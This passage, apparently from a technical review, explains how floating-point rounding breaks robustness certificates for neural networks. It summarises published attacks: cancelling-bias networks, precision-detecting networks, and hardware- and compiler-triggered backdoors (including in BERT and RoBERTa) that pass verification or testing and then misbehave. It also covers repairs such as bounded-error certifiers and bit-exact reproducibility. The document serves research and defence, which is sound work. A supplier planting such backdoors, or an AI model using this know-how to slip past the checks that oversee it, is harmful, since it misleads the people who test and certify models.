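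Jin and colleagues consider their attack stronger because it works on unaltered test images, whereas Jia and Rinard had to darken theirs. But Jin and colleagues fitted the radius to each image, while Jia and Rinard kept it fixed. Both attacks give the verifier a case where the true margin is almost exactly zero, which Jia and Rinard reach by adjusting the image and Jin and colleagues by adjusting the radius.

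Rounding errors can also break the guarantees of an incomplete verifier, although such verifiers seem better protected because they don't certify these borderline cases. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard then built a network specifically to defeat it. In exact arithmetic, one neuron's input never exceeds zero, so the neuron never switches on. The competing class has a constant score of 10^-7, and a rounding error larger than that in the neuron's input changes the network's answer. CROWN certified the network, but all five implementations violated the certificate.

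### When the proof depends on random noise

Randomized smoothing is a method that scales to larger networks, because it treats the classifier as a black box. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. If the winning class has probability p > 1/2 under noise of standard deviation σ, a theorem says that the vote can't change within distance

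σ × Φ^-1(p),

where Φ^-1(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.994, the radius is about 1.26. Since p comes from a sample, typically of 100,000 noisy copies, the certificate has a small stated chance of being wrong, such as 0.1%.

The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier. It relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs, which makes a vote at one input informative about the vote at the other. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that rounding can destroy this overlap. When a computer adds noise to a number a, it rounds away some of the noise's last digits, which leaves a trace of a in the result. Their one-line classifier looks for that trace by checking whether

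(x − a) + a = x

holds exactly in floating point. With a = 210/255, noisy copies of a passed essentially every time, but only 46% of noisy copies of 0 did. The standard procedure therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around a, although the vote at 0, which is only 0.82 away, goes to the other class.

An image has thousands of numbers, so the traces add up. Voráček and Hein estimate that a noisy copy of a typical CIFAR-10 image has about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of a particular neighbour whose values each differ by at most 2/255. They built a classifier that smoothing certified as robust within distance 3 of all 1,000 test images they used, yet every image had an adversarial example within distance 1.

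The repair rounds the noisy image to whole brightness levels before the classifier sees it. The noise then has a finite number of possible values, so the program can compute their probabilities once, to high precision, and choose among them with random integers instead of adding noise in floating point. On CIFAR-10 this took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82, as long as every image reused the same noise. In one typical setting, 60.0% of images were correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5, compared with 60.2% before the repair. For the one-line classifier, the repaired method certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

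So the theorem still holds once the noise is restated for finite precision, with almost no downside for images. It is less clear whether the old procedure ever fails on an ordinary classifier. Jin and colleagues reported successful attacks on smoothed MNIST classifiers for up to 21.11% of images, but Voráček and Hein couldn't reproduce this. They point out that the attack seems to count a simple majority in a random sample as a change of class, and that it tries many candidates, so some will appear to succeed by luck.

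### A verified certifier with exact arithmetic

Murray targeted a Lipschitz certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray published in 2025. It computes L and does the check with exact fractions, so it never rounds, and a machine-checked proof shows that the program is correct. This eliminates one of the two sources of error, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

There was reason to expect no counterexamples to Lipschitz certificates. A Lipschitz certifier overestimates how fast the margin can fall, which might leave enough slack to cover rounding errors. An exact solver leaves no slack because it computes the smallest margin itself.

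Murray tested the certifier on three FP32 networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The search started at a test image, moved until the class changed, and then closed in on the boundary from both sides to find a certified point and a nearby point with a different class. It found 30 false certificates for each network before Murray stopped it, and exact arithmetic confirmed every pair. The radii of these certificates depend on the precision of the format.

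| Format in which the network ran | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| FP64 | 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |
| FP32 | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| FP16 | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |

The reason takes a line of algebra. Let r and r' be the rounding errors in the computed margins at x and x', which are a distance e apart, and let s be the rate at which the exact margin really falls between them. Then

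computed m(x') = [computed m(x) − L × e] + (L − s) × e − (r − r').

The term in square brackets is the amount by which x passed the check, and (L − s) × e is the slack in the certifier's bound. The class can change only if r − r' is larger than their sum. The bracketed term can be tiny if x is close to the boundary. The slack shrinks in proportion to e, but the rounding error doesn't. If L − s is 5 and the rounding error is 10^-6, the slack is 1.5 at e = 0.3 but only 5 × 10^-8 at e = 10^-8, which is smaller than the rounding error.

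These certificates prove that the certifier is unsound for the deployed network, but a change of 10^-6 is too small to matter in practice. Murray therefore ran a second search at the three networks' standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, starting from unaltered test images and allowing only ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The certifier accepts roughly 96%, 84% and 46% of the test images, and the search found none of these that the FP32 network would misclassify after a permitted change. It could have missed some, since it doesn't try every permitted change.

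### Biases that cancel

Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and giving the output layer biases that subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel, with the small side effect that the ReLUs in that layer no longer cut off negative values. Biases don't affect how fast a network's output changes, so L stays exactly the same.

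The large biases don't cancel exactly in FP32. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.3 and an output weight of 0.75, so it should contribute 0.225 to a score. Adding a bias of 1,000,000 to the activation gives 1,000,000.3, which rounds to 1,000,000.3125 because FP32 numbers of that size are 0.0625 apart. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 750,000.234375, which rounds to 750,000.25. Subtracting 750,000 to remove the bias's contribution leaves 0.25, an error of 11%. Without the large bias, the error would be around a millionth of a percent. Over the whole network, the biases increased the rounding error in the outputs by a factor of about a million.

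The altered network looks normal. Its test accuracy is 98.33%, down from 98.40%, and the certifier accepts 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius. The same search showed that at least 24 of these certificates (0.25%) are wrong, because the network puts an image within the radius in a different class. With biases of 3 and 4 million, the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks lost less than two points of accuracy each, and the search showed that at least 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) of their certificates are wrong.

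### Does caution absorb the rounding?

Voráček and Hein predicted in 2022 that rounding would hardly matter for Lipschitz methods. They argued that FP32 errors are around 10^-8 per layer and that networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant L won't magnify them much. Murray's results support this for trained networks, but they also show that the argument overlooks large biases. A small L limits how far an error grows in later layers, but it doesn't prevent large biases from creating large errors, because L doesn't depend on the biases.

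Putting the attacks side by side shows how much each one had to arrange.

| Attack | Weights | Image | Radius | False certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard, exact solver | trained | darkened to the verifier's limit | fixed | 82 in 320 attempts |
| Jin and colleagues, exact solver | trained | unaltered | fitted to each image | 1,531 of 9,671 |
| Murray, Lipschitz check in FP32 | trained | close to the boundary | up to 2 × 10^-6 | 30 per network, then stopped |
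| Murray, Lipschitz check in FP32 | trained | unaltered | standard | none found |
| Murray, Lipschitz check in FP32 | large cancelling biases | unaltered | standard | 24, 204 and 370 |
| Zombori and colleagues, exact solver | hidden switch | unaltered | fixed | every certificate |

With trained weights, false certificates appeared only where someone had chosen the image or the radius to leave almost no margin. If a network is trained in good faith and run in FP32, a Lipschitz certifier seems conservative enough to avoid false certificates for ordinary images at a standard radius. Smaller formats leave a smaller safety margin. The smallest standard radius, 0.141, is about 70,000 times the largest radius at which Murray found a false certificate in FP32, but only about 16 times the largest in FP16. Murray ran the search from unaltered test images only in FP32.

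The situation is different when the network's supplier wants it to pass. Jia and Rinard describe a buyer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. Voráček and Hein imagine a company that obtains fake certificates for a regulator's test images, much as carmakers programmed diesel engines to recognize an emissions test.

A fixed safety allowance, such as certifying at 0.1 and promising only 0.09999, wouldn't stop such a supplier. Jin and colleagues report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier with adversarial examples inside the computed radius, even after subtracting 0.1 from that radius. The allowance has to depend on the particular network's rounding error, and the Lipschitz check doesn't measure that error. The original and altered MNIST networks have the same L and nearly the same margins, so the check can't distinguish them. Murray's repaired certifier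 subtracts a proven bound on the rounding error from each margin, and it certifies none of the refuted images.

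## Does a proof still hold on the machine where the network runs?

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs are always true of the real-arithmetic network, and practically sound if they are always true of the deployed network. The certifier that Murray attacked never rounds and is theoretically sound, but it is not practically sound, because FP32 networks violated its certificates.

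Many verifiers compute an interval for each output. The interval is theoretically sound if it contains the exact output, and practically sound if it contains every value the machine might return. An interval can have either property without the other. The machine can return different values from run to run if the order of addition varies.

Szász and colleagues claim that every state-of-the-art verifier they know of lacks practical soundness. Adding three numbers is enough to show the problem.

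### A correct interval that misses the machine's answer

Interval arithmetic accounts for its own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact result stays between them.

In FP64, the result of 2^53 + 1 + 1 depends on the order of addition. The numbers just above 2^53 are 2 apart, so 2^53 + 1 falls halfway between two of them. The tie-breaking rule rounds it down to 2^53, and the same happens when the second 1 is added. If the two 1s are added first, the result is 2^53 + 2. A slide by Szász (2025) gives both results.

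| Order of addition | FP64 result | Exact sum | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

In the first two rows, rounding removes both 1s, but the interval is wide enough to account for the loss. In the last row, the 1s add up to 2 and nothing needs rounding, so the interval is a single number.

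Suppose the verifier adds in the order of the last row and the machine adds in the order of the first. The verifier proves that the sum is 2^53 + 2, which is true in exact arithmetic, but the machine returns 2^53. If the network then subtracts 2^53, the verifier proves that the answer is 2, but the machine returns 0.

### Which orders a verifier can cover

Interval arithmetic is practically sound for a sum if it uses the machine's number format and adds in the machine's order. Suppose the machine's running total is inside the verifier's interval after some number of additions. When both add the same next term, the machine's new total is still between the verifier's new bounds before rounding. The verifier rounds its lower bound down and its upper bound up, so rounding can't move the machine's total outside the interval. The same argument applies to every later addition.

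The verifier's interval can miss the machine's result if the verifier isn't given the order in which the machine adds the terms. Whatever order the verifier uses, at some point it adds two of the original terms to each other. Suppose those two terms are 1, a third is 2^53 and the rest are 0. In double precision, the verifier's interval contains only 2^53 + 2, but a machine that adds the 1s to 2^53 one at a time returns 2^53.

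Sorting the terms first doesn't help. Smallest-first is the order that fails in the last row of the table. Largest-first gives the wide interval in that example, but it fails on the numbers 2^53, −2^53 and 1. The two large numbers cancel exactly, so the verifier gets the interval [1, 1], while a machine that computes (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 returns 0.

The verifier could instead try every order and keep the lowest and highest results. If a + b and b + a count as the same, the number of ways to add n numbers is

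1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3).

Three numbers can be added in 3 ways, ten in about 34 million and twenty in about 8 × 10^21, and a single neuron may add up thousands. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the extreme results is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. In *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*, Kao and Wang proved that it is NP-hard to find the order with the smallest worst-case error when the numbers have mixed signs. This related result doesn't settle the conjecture, because a verifier needs the most extreme result rather than the most accurate order.

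Even if the conjecture is true, it only rules out an efficient way to find the exact range of results. A looser range is easy to compute, because the worst-case bound on rounding error holds for every order of summation. For 2^53 + 1 + 1 that bound is just over 2, so an interval extending that far on either side of the exact sum covers all three rows of the table. Murray's repaired certifier relies on bounds of this kind, but with many terms they can use up the whole margin the proof depends on.

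### Networks that detect where they run

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the execution environment. One kind detects the precision by computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 1 in FP64 and 0 in FP32. Their MNIST network of this kind is 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. Random guessing would be about 10% accurate, so the errors at the second precision are systematic.

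None of the tested verifier configurations caught this. FP64 evaluates the sum without rounding, so a verifier that works in FP64 gets the interval [1, 1], with no sign that FP32 returns 0.

Other variants behave differently depending on the order of addition. All the configurations detected the easiest of these variants and missed the hardest. The table for 2^53 + 1 + 1 shows how both can happen. If the verifier adds in an order that requires rounding, its interval widens enough to include the machine's result, and it does not certify the network. If its order happens to be exact, the interval shrinks to one number and the verifier misses the other behaviour. A more accurate calculation in the verifier can therefore make such a network harder to detect.

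In this case, a verifier's result can be entirely correct for the real-arithmetic network and still be wrong for the network the machine runs. The backdoor that Zombori and colleagues hid from MIPVerify involved a different failure. The solver's result was wrong even for the real-arithmetic network, and computing with exact fractions would have corrected it.

One counterexample proves that a verifier isn't practically sound, so the experiment establishes this for the verifiers it covered. It doesn't measure how often certificates fail for networks that nobody has tampered with.

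### Backdoors that depend on the chip

Different chips give different results even without an attacker. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used a matrix multiplication to add up the squares of 10,000 entries, each equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994, which is 1 FP32 step below 1, and an H100 returned 0.99999905, which is 16 steps below.

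In their attack, a company gets a network from someone else, tests it on one kind of chip and runs it on another. The attacker chooses an image in advance and wants the network to classify it correctly on the first chip and wrongly on the second. To do this, the attacker alters the network so that it gives two classes almost the same score for that image, and the difference in rounding between the chips decides which one wins. This is like a near-tie between two tokens in a language model, except that the attacker has arranged it. The image contains no trigger, and anyone who investigates the mistake on the first chip will see the right answer.

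Möller and colleagues tried this on three standard image classifiers: ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a vision transformer. They used five NVIDIA platforms, including an A100 in virtualized mode, and made 100 attempts for each pair of platforms. In FP32, the average success rate for each platform was between 94% and 100%, except when ResNet-18 ran on the ordinary and virtualized A100, which computed identical bits and so left no difference to exploit. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

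FP32 nearly eliminated diverging answers when Yuan and colleagues tested language models. It gives no protection here, because the attacker can make the gap between the two scores as small as the rounding error. The attack's success rate stays above 50% for up to four chosen images in the same network, but larger sets make it ineffective. A more selective version, in which only one of the platforms misclassifies the image, worked in 64% to 99% of attempts, depending on the network and the platform.

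A robustness verifier would probably not certify the chosen image, since two of its classes are nearly tied and it is therefore very close to a decision boundary. But only the attacker knows which image to check. The main danger is therefore to ordinary testing, because a network can pass its tests on one chip and behave very differently on another.

Möller and colleagues tested four defences:

- Adding noise to the input had little effect until the noise was about 1,000 times the spacing between neighbouring floating-point numbers.
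- Changing the batch size removed the backdoor in some deployments and left it almost intact in others.
- Running the FP32 networks in mixed precision reduced the success rate to between 10% and 25%.
- Fine-tuning on clean data worked best. After a single step, about 6% of the backdoors still worked in the vision transformer, 0.3% in ResNet-18 and none in EfficientNetV2-S.

Fine-tuning is recommended, but it changes the weights, so any certificate for the original network no longer applies and the new network has to be verified again.

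### Backdoors that depend on the compiler

The software can play the same role as the chip. A deep learning compiler translates a network into a faster program, partly by merging operations. For instance, it may replace

(0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1

with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal over the real numbers, but they round at different points.

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) first tested how compilation affects normal image classifiers, using three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) on a CPU and a GPU. Compilation always changed the outputs, by 10^-6 at most, but never changed the predicted class of any of the 100 test images sampled for each network.

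They then took the position of an attacker who publishes a network for others to download and compile. The network behaves normally until it is compiled, after which a small patch in the corner of an image makes it output a class the attacker chose. Much as in the detectors of Szász and colleagues, an early part of the network magnifies the tiny difference between compiled and uncompiled arithmetic, and later layers respond to it. Unlike the hardware attack, this attack isn't limited to a few chosen images. Quantization can also activate a hidden backdoor.

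The attack succeeded on all six image classifiers that Chen and colleagues tried. Before compilation, the patch produced the attacker's class no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors scored the networks similarly to clean ones. After compilation, the patch worked on 96.6% to 100% of test images, which the abstract gives as 100%. On images without the patch, the compiled and original networks agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so a developer comparing the two would see almost no difference.

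One small classifier was also vulnerable with two other compilers, TensorRT and one based on MLIR. The attack worked about 99% of the time on the text models BERT and RoBERTa. The success rate varies a lot if the attacker prepares the network for a different compiler than the victim uses. An attacker can also target a single setting. In one test, the patch worked on 99.79% of images with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, and on about 10.8%, roughly the rate of chance, in the other five settings.

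Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect in networks that nobody had tampered with. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and searched for images where the top two classes were almost tied. In 31 of the models, they found a pattern of pixels that made compilation change the model's answer at least 80% of the time, even with random values in the remaining pixels.

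These patterns are large and came from a deliberate search, so the figure of 31 in 100 isn't evidence about ordinary photographs. The clean networks in the main experiment are a better guide to ordinary use. Compiling them changed the predicted class for at most 6 in 10,000 test images.

Fine-tuning was less effective against the compiler attack than against the hardware attack, probably because a near-tie is easier to disturb than a switch built into the network. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered the compiler attack's success rate from 100% to 24% and 18%, where chance is about 10%. Compiler verification tools don't yet solve the problem either, because they check mainly for logical errors, and rounding differences can appear even when the compiler's logic is correct. Chen and colleagues leave formal checking of numerical differences to future work.

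### What a fixed environment requires

One response is to make the arithmetic the same on every run and prove guarantees for that arithmetic. The positive result of Szász and colleagues supports this approach, since interval arithmetic is sound when it follows the order in which the machine performs operations. The operator then has to know that order and keep it from changing, and the verifier has to reproduce it.

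There is good evidence that a network's computation can be reproduced bit for bit, at least when the network is run after training. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran a range of open language models on NVIDIA chips with unmodified software and no special settings for determinism. Repeated runs under the same conditions normally gave the same bits, even on different cards of the same type.

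The only real randomness came from atomic additions, whose order depends on thread timing. Cankaya found them only in certain programs that unpack integer-quantized weights. Atomic additions are more common in training, which the experiments didn't cover.

Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the exact bits a graphics chip will produce. For the attention layers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values on a text of 4,000 tokens. The program had to reproduce details that the standard model of rounding leaves out. For example, the matrix units of an A100 add eight products at a time to a running total. They align the numbers in a 26-bit window and drop any bits that fall outside it, whereas IEEE arithmetic would round to the nearest value. A verifier that models the machine's actual arithmetic has to account for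 these details.

*Hawkeye* (2026) uncovers such details without documentation by making a group of products sum to zero. If the group never affects the final result, the chip must be adding those products together before anything else.

According to Cankaya, anyone who wants to reproduce a computation exactly needs a record of:

- the model of chip;
- the exact weights, in the format used;
- how the work is divided among several chips;
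- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels;
- the batch size at every step.

A certificate for a fixed environment would have to specify the same things. Batch-invariant kernels take the last item off the list.

Some of these can change without the operator noticing. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, note that the graphics driver sometimes does the last stage of compilation when a program loads, so a driver update can change the results. Many systems also use an autotuner, which times hundreds of versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, and those versions may add numbers in different orders. Cankaya compared versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, and found no difference between 12.8 and 12.9 on an A100, but internal activations differed by 1% to 5% between 11.8 and 12.1.

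Software makers guarantee reproducible results only under narrow conditions. Intel guarantees identical results from its oneMKL library only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same. Yang and colleagues add that fixing the type of instructions can more than halve the library's speed. PyTorch's guarantee for its deterministic mode covers only a single release on a single platform.

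An operator may not know which order a library uses. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication, is closed-source, so Yang and colleagues inferred its order from experiments. Their own kernels then matched its output bit for bit on three kinds of chip, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS. They also built a checker that can prove two compiled kernels always return the same bits. It sometimes fails to recognize equivalent kernels, but its design prevents it from accepting kernels whose outputs differ. With a checker like this, an operator could switch to a faster kernel without redoing a proof.

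Anyone else who relies on the certificate also needs to know that the operator used the stated environment. Cankaya suggests checking this by recomputing a random sample of outputs, because the rounding errors act as a fingerprint of the hardware and software. If an operator misreports 0.1% of the records, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Cankaya intends the check for international agreements on AI development between parties that don't trust each other, but a buyer could also use it on a supplier.

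A more radical solution is to make the order of addition irrelevant. *CertiSum* (2026) distinguishes a repeatable order, which gives the same bits on every run of one implementation, from exact accumulation, which gives the same bits in any order and on any hardware. Exact accumulation keeps the running total in a register wide enough that only the final result needs rounding. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) describes an earlier version that cuts the numbers into aligned slices and adds each slice exactly.

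For FP64, this takes a register of 2,098 bits for a sum and 4,288 bits for a sum of products, and Yang and colleagues report that it takes several times the normal work. Small formats need far fewer bits. A product of two FP4 numbers is a multiple of 0.25 and at most 36 in magnitude, so the sum of a block of 32 such products fits in 13 bits plus a sign. Adding blocks with different scales requires a wider register. FP4 has the largest rounding errors of any format in common use, but it is also one of the easiest formats for making a sum independent of its order.

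## What does it take to prove something about the network as executed?

A verifier can either bound the effect of rounding or model it exactly. Bounding it means proving a property of the real-arithmetic network with some margin, then showing that the effect of rounding can't exceed that margin. Modeling it exactly means accounting for every bit the machine computes. Bounding is much faster, but it rejects some networks that satisfy the property when executed.

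### Why the Lipschitz check needs an extra term

The certifier that Murray attacked accepts an input x if its margin m(x) is more than L × e, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin and e is the radius. Increasing L doesn't fix the certifier, because no useful value of L also holds for the deployed network.

An FP16 neuron that adds a bias of 1 to its input can amplify a small input change 2,048 times, although the exact function has a slope of 1. If the input is 2^-11, the sum is halfway between two FP16 numbers and rounds down to 1. The next FP16 input is only 0.00000048 larger, but its sum rounds up to 1.00098. In FP32 the jump is smaller, but the same construction amplifies the change about 17 million times. A Lipschitz constant L that covered such jumps would be far too large to certify anything.

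Murray therefore keeps the L of the real-arithmetic network and bounds the rounding error separately. Let E(0) be a bound on the rounding error in the margin at x itself, and let E(e) be a bound that holds for every input within distance e. For any such input x',

computed m(x') ≥ exact m(x') − E(e),

exact m(x') ≥ exact m(x) − L × e,

exact m(x) ≥ computed m(x) − E(0).

The argument moves from the deployed network to the real-arithmetic one at x', uses L there, and moves back at x. Chaining the three lines gives the new check:

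computed m(x) − L × e − E(0) − E(e) > 0.

If this holds against every competing class, rounding can't change the answer anywhere in the region.

### Bounding the error layer by layer

E(e) has to cover infinitely many inputs, so the certifier can't measure it by running the network. Instead, it computes two upper bounds for each layer: r, on the length of the exact activation vector, and D, on the distance between that vector and the computed one.

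Both depend on how far a layer's weights can stretch a vector. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The certifier also needs ‖|W|‖, the spectral norm of W with its minus signs removed, because the bound on rounding error depends on the absolute values of the products. For a ReLU layer with n inputs,

new r = ‖W‖ × r + ‖b‖,

new D = (‖W‖ + k‖|W|‖) × D + k‖|W|‖ × r + u‖b‖,

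where k = (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1 accounts for the n roundings in the sum of products and one more when the bias is added. (A very small term for subnormal numbers is left out here.) The first part of D is the error from earlier layers, stretched by this one. The rest is new error, which is proportional to the size of the activations and the bias. The calculation starts with D = 0 and r = ‖x‖ + e.

This analysis is valid only if no number overflows. Before computing D for a layer, the certifier uses r + D from the previous layer to bound the largest possible product and sum, and it does not certify if either could exceed the format's maximum. A similar formula for the last layer covers the difference between two scores. It adds the rounding errors of the two scores because they may not cancel.

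### A two-neuron example

Take a network with inputs x1 and x2 and two classes, whose scores are

ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2).

At x = (3, 4) the scores are 7 and 0, so the margin is 7. The first layer's weight matrix has a spectral norm of √2, and subtracting one score from the other can multiply a difference by another √2, so L = 2. Without the minus sign, the matrix's spectral norm would be 2. In FP16, k is 0.00147. The bounds for a radius of 3 are as follows.

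| Quantity | At x | Anywhere within distance 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 5 | 8 |
| r after the first layer | 7.07 | 11.31 |
| D after the first layer | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Error in the margin | E(0) = 0.035 | E(3) = 0.057 |

The check gives 7 − 6 − 0.035 − 0.057 = 0.908, which is positive, so x is certified. At a radius of 3.48, the real-arithmetic check still passes with 0.04 to spare, but the rounding terms add up to 0.095, so the new check fails. The largest radius the new check accepts is about 3.45, compared with 3.5 for the real-arithmetic check. The real distance to the decision boundary is 4, so using the Lipschitz constant reduces the certified radius by 0.5, about ten times as much as rounding does, even in FP16.

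If we add 1,000 to both hidden neurons and subtract 1,000 from both scores, as in Murray's attack, L is still 2. The margin rises to 8 because the second ReLU no longer sets a negative value to zero, so the old check passes more easily. But the large activations raise the two rounding terms from 0.09 to 9.9, and the new check rejects the input.

The certificate holds for every order of addition, but Murray's machine-checked proof covers only sequential addition. A standard textbook result extends the guarantee to the other orders.

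### Norms that are never too small

The certificate is invalid if the computed value of ‖W‖ is even slightly below the true one. Power iteration, the common method for computing spectral norms, approaches the true value from below. Murray instead uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above.

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is easy to compute and never smaller than the spectral norm. But on Murray's hidden layers, simple bounds of this kind were 4 to 16 times too large, and multiplying them across the layers inflates L by a factor of at least 10,000. Gram iteration tightens the bound by repeatedly replacing the matrix A with AᵀA, which squares its spectral norm. After several rounds the largest direction dominates, so the Frobenius norm is nearly equal to the spectral norm, and taking one square root per round gives a bound for the original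 matrix. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 4, the spectral norm is 4, and the bounds after zero to three rounds are 5, 4.28, 4.05 and 4.002.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray computed the norms in exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs the matrix products in FP64, bounds the rounding error of each product and adds that bound to the result. Computing all the norms for the CIFAR-10 network this way takes 19.5 seconds, and the results match the exact calculation to about ten digits.

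### How many certificates survive

Murray tested the certifier on five image classifiers and on HIGGS, a physics task with 28 measured features and 500,000 test inputs. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, used here in two versions, with 62 and 47 classes. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified at each network's standard radius.

| Test set | Inputs | Real arithmetic | FP32 | FP32 with measurements |
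|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 10,000 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 116,323 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 18,800 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| HIGGS | 500,000 | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |

The last column comes from also running each input through an FP64 copy of the network. The distance between the FP32 and FP64 activations, plus a bound on the tiny FP64 error, replaces the worst-case D at x. The FP64 run also shows how large the activations are, which tightens the bound over the whole region.

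CIFAR-10 loses 27 percentage points without these measurements. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses only 1.2, so network size doesn't explain the loss. The loss depends on the ratio of the input's length to the radius, because rounding error grows with the input and L × e grows with the radius. This ratio is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST. On average, the rounding terms in the CIFAR-10 check are slightly larger than L × e.

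Width also matters, but less. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the loss rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points. Using the measurements kept the loss to at most 1.4 points.

The certifier rejected all the false certificates Murray found, and it certified nothing at the standard radius on the networks with large cancelling biases. In FP64 it certified the same inputs as the real-arithmetic check. In FP16 it certified nothing, because the bounds become useless when layers have hundreds or thousands of inputs. That failure is weak evidence that the FP16 networks aren't robust. Many chips add FP16 products in FP32, which would reduce the error considerably, but Murray's theory doesn't model this yet.

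The program also handles only dense networks (every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer) with ReLU activations. The theory is somewhat broader, but it assumes that the activation function itself doesn't round, which excludes sigmoid and tanh. It also assumes ordinary sums of products, so it doesn't cover the Winograd convolutions that Jia and Rinard found easiest to attack. A proof assistant checked the theorems, but nobody has formally verified the certifier's roughly 2,000 lines of Python, so a bug there could still produce a false certificate.

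### The price of widening every product

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, accounts for rounding as it propagates bounds. Its GPU version, GPUPoly, widens the range of each product by one floating-point step in each direction before adding it to the total. GPUPoly also rounds its own bounds outward to keep its calculation sound.

In FP64 this widening doesn't reduce what GPUPoly can certify on Murray's networks. In FP32 it compounds through the layers, and GPUPoly as shipped certifies almost no images on four of the five image networks. Murray therefore built a version that does its own arithmetic in FP64 and allows for FP32 rounding only in the products. It leaves out most of the rounding in the additions, so it isn't a sound FP32 verifier, but it gives an upper limit on what GPUPoly's approach could achieve. The table shows the percentage of test images that are both correctly classified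 and certified.

| Test set | Murray, real | Murray, FP32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, generous FP32 | GPUPoly, FP32 as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 90.5 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 | 0 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

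On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's more detailed analysis gives better results in real arithmetic, but Murray's certifier does better once rounding is included. Murray's certifier adds one error term to each margin, while GPUPoly applies a correction to every product, and each correction affects all the later products. Murray's certifier is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while GPUPoly takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

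The absolute scores aren't quite comparable. All of these networks were trained to have a small global Lipschitz constant, which suits Murray's method, but GPUPoly had the advantage of certifying a smaller region around each image. The drop from each tool's own real-arithmetic score is better evidence of the effect of rounding.

Careful rounding of bounds is still not standard practice. Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that the verifier PyRAT rounds its bounds outward on a CPU but can't do so on a GPU, because PyTorch gives no control over rounding direction. They propose JET, a GPU solver that does control it. This protects the verifier's own calculation from rounding error, but JET still models the network in real arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed network would have to be accounted for separately.

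### Reasoning about every bit

Existing tools can prove properties of C programs, including programs that use floating-point numbers. In principle, one could write a network as C code and run such a tool on it. The proof would then be about the rounded arithmetic, so no margin for rounding error would be needed.

Manino and colleagues tested this idea with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems with known answers. Each problem is a C program with a property that either always holds (450 problems) or has a counterexample (462). The programs range from single activation functions, such as SoftSign, to networks with 170,000 parameters. Eight leading tools each got 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, they gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

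| Kind of problem | Number | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
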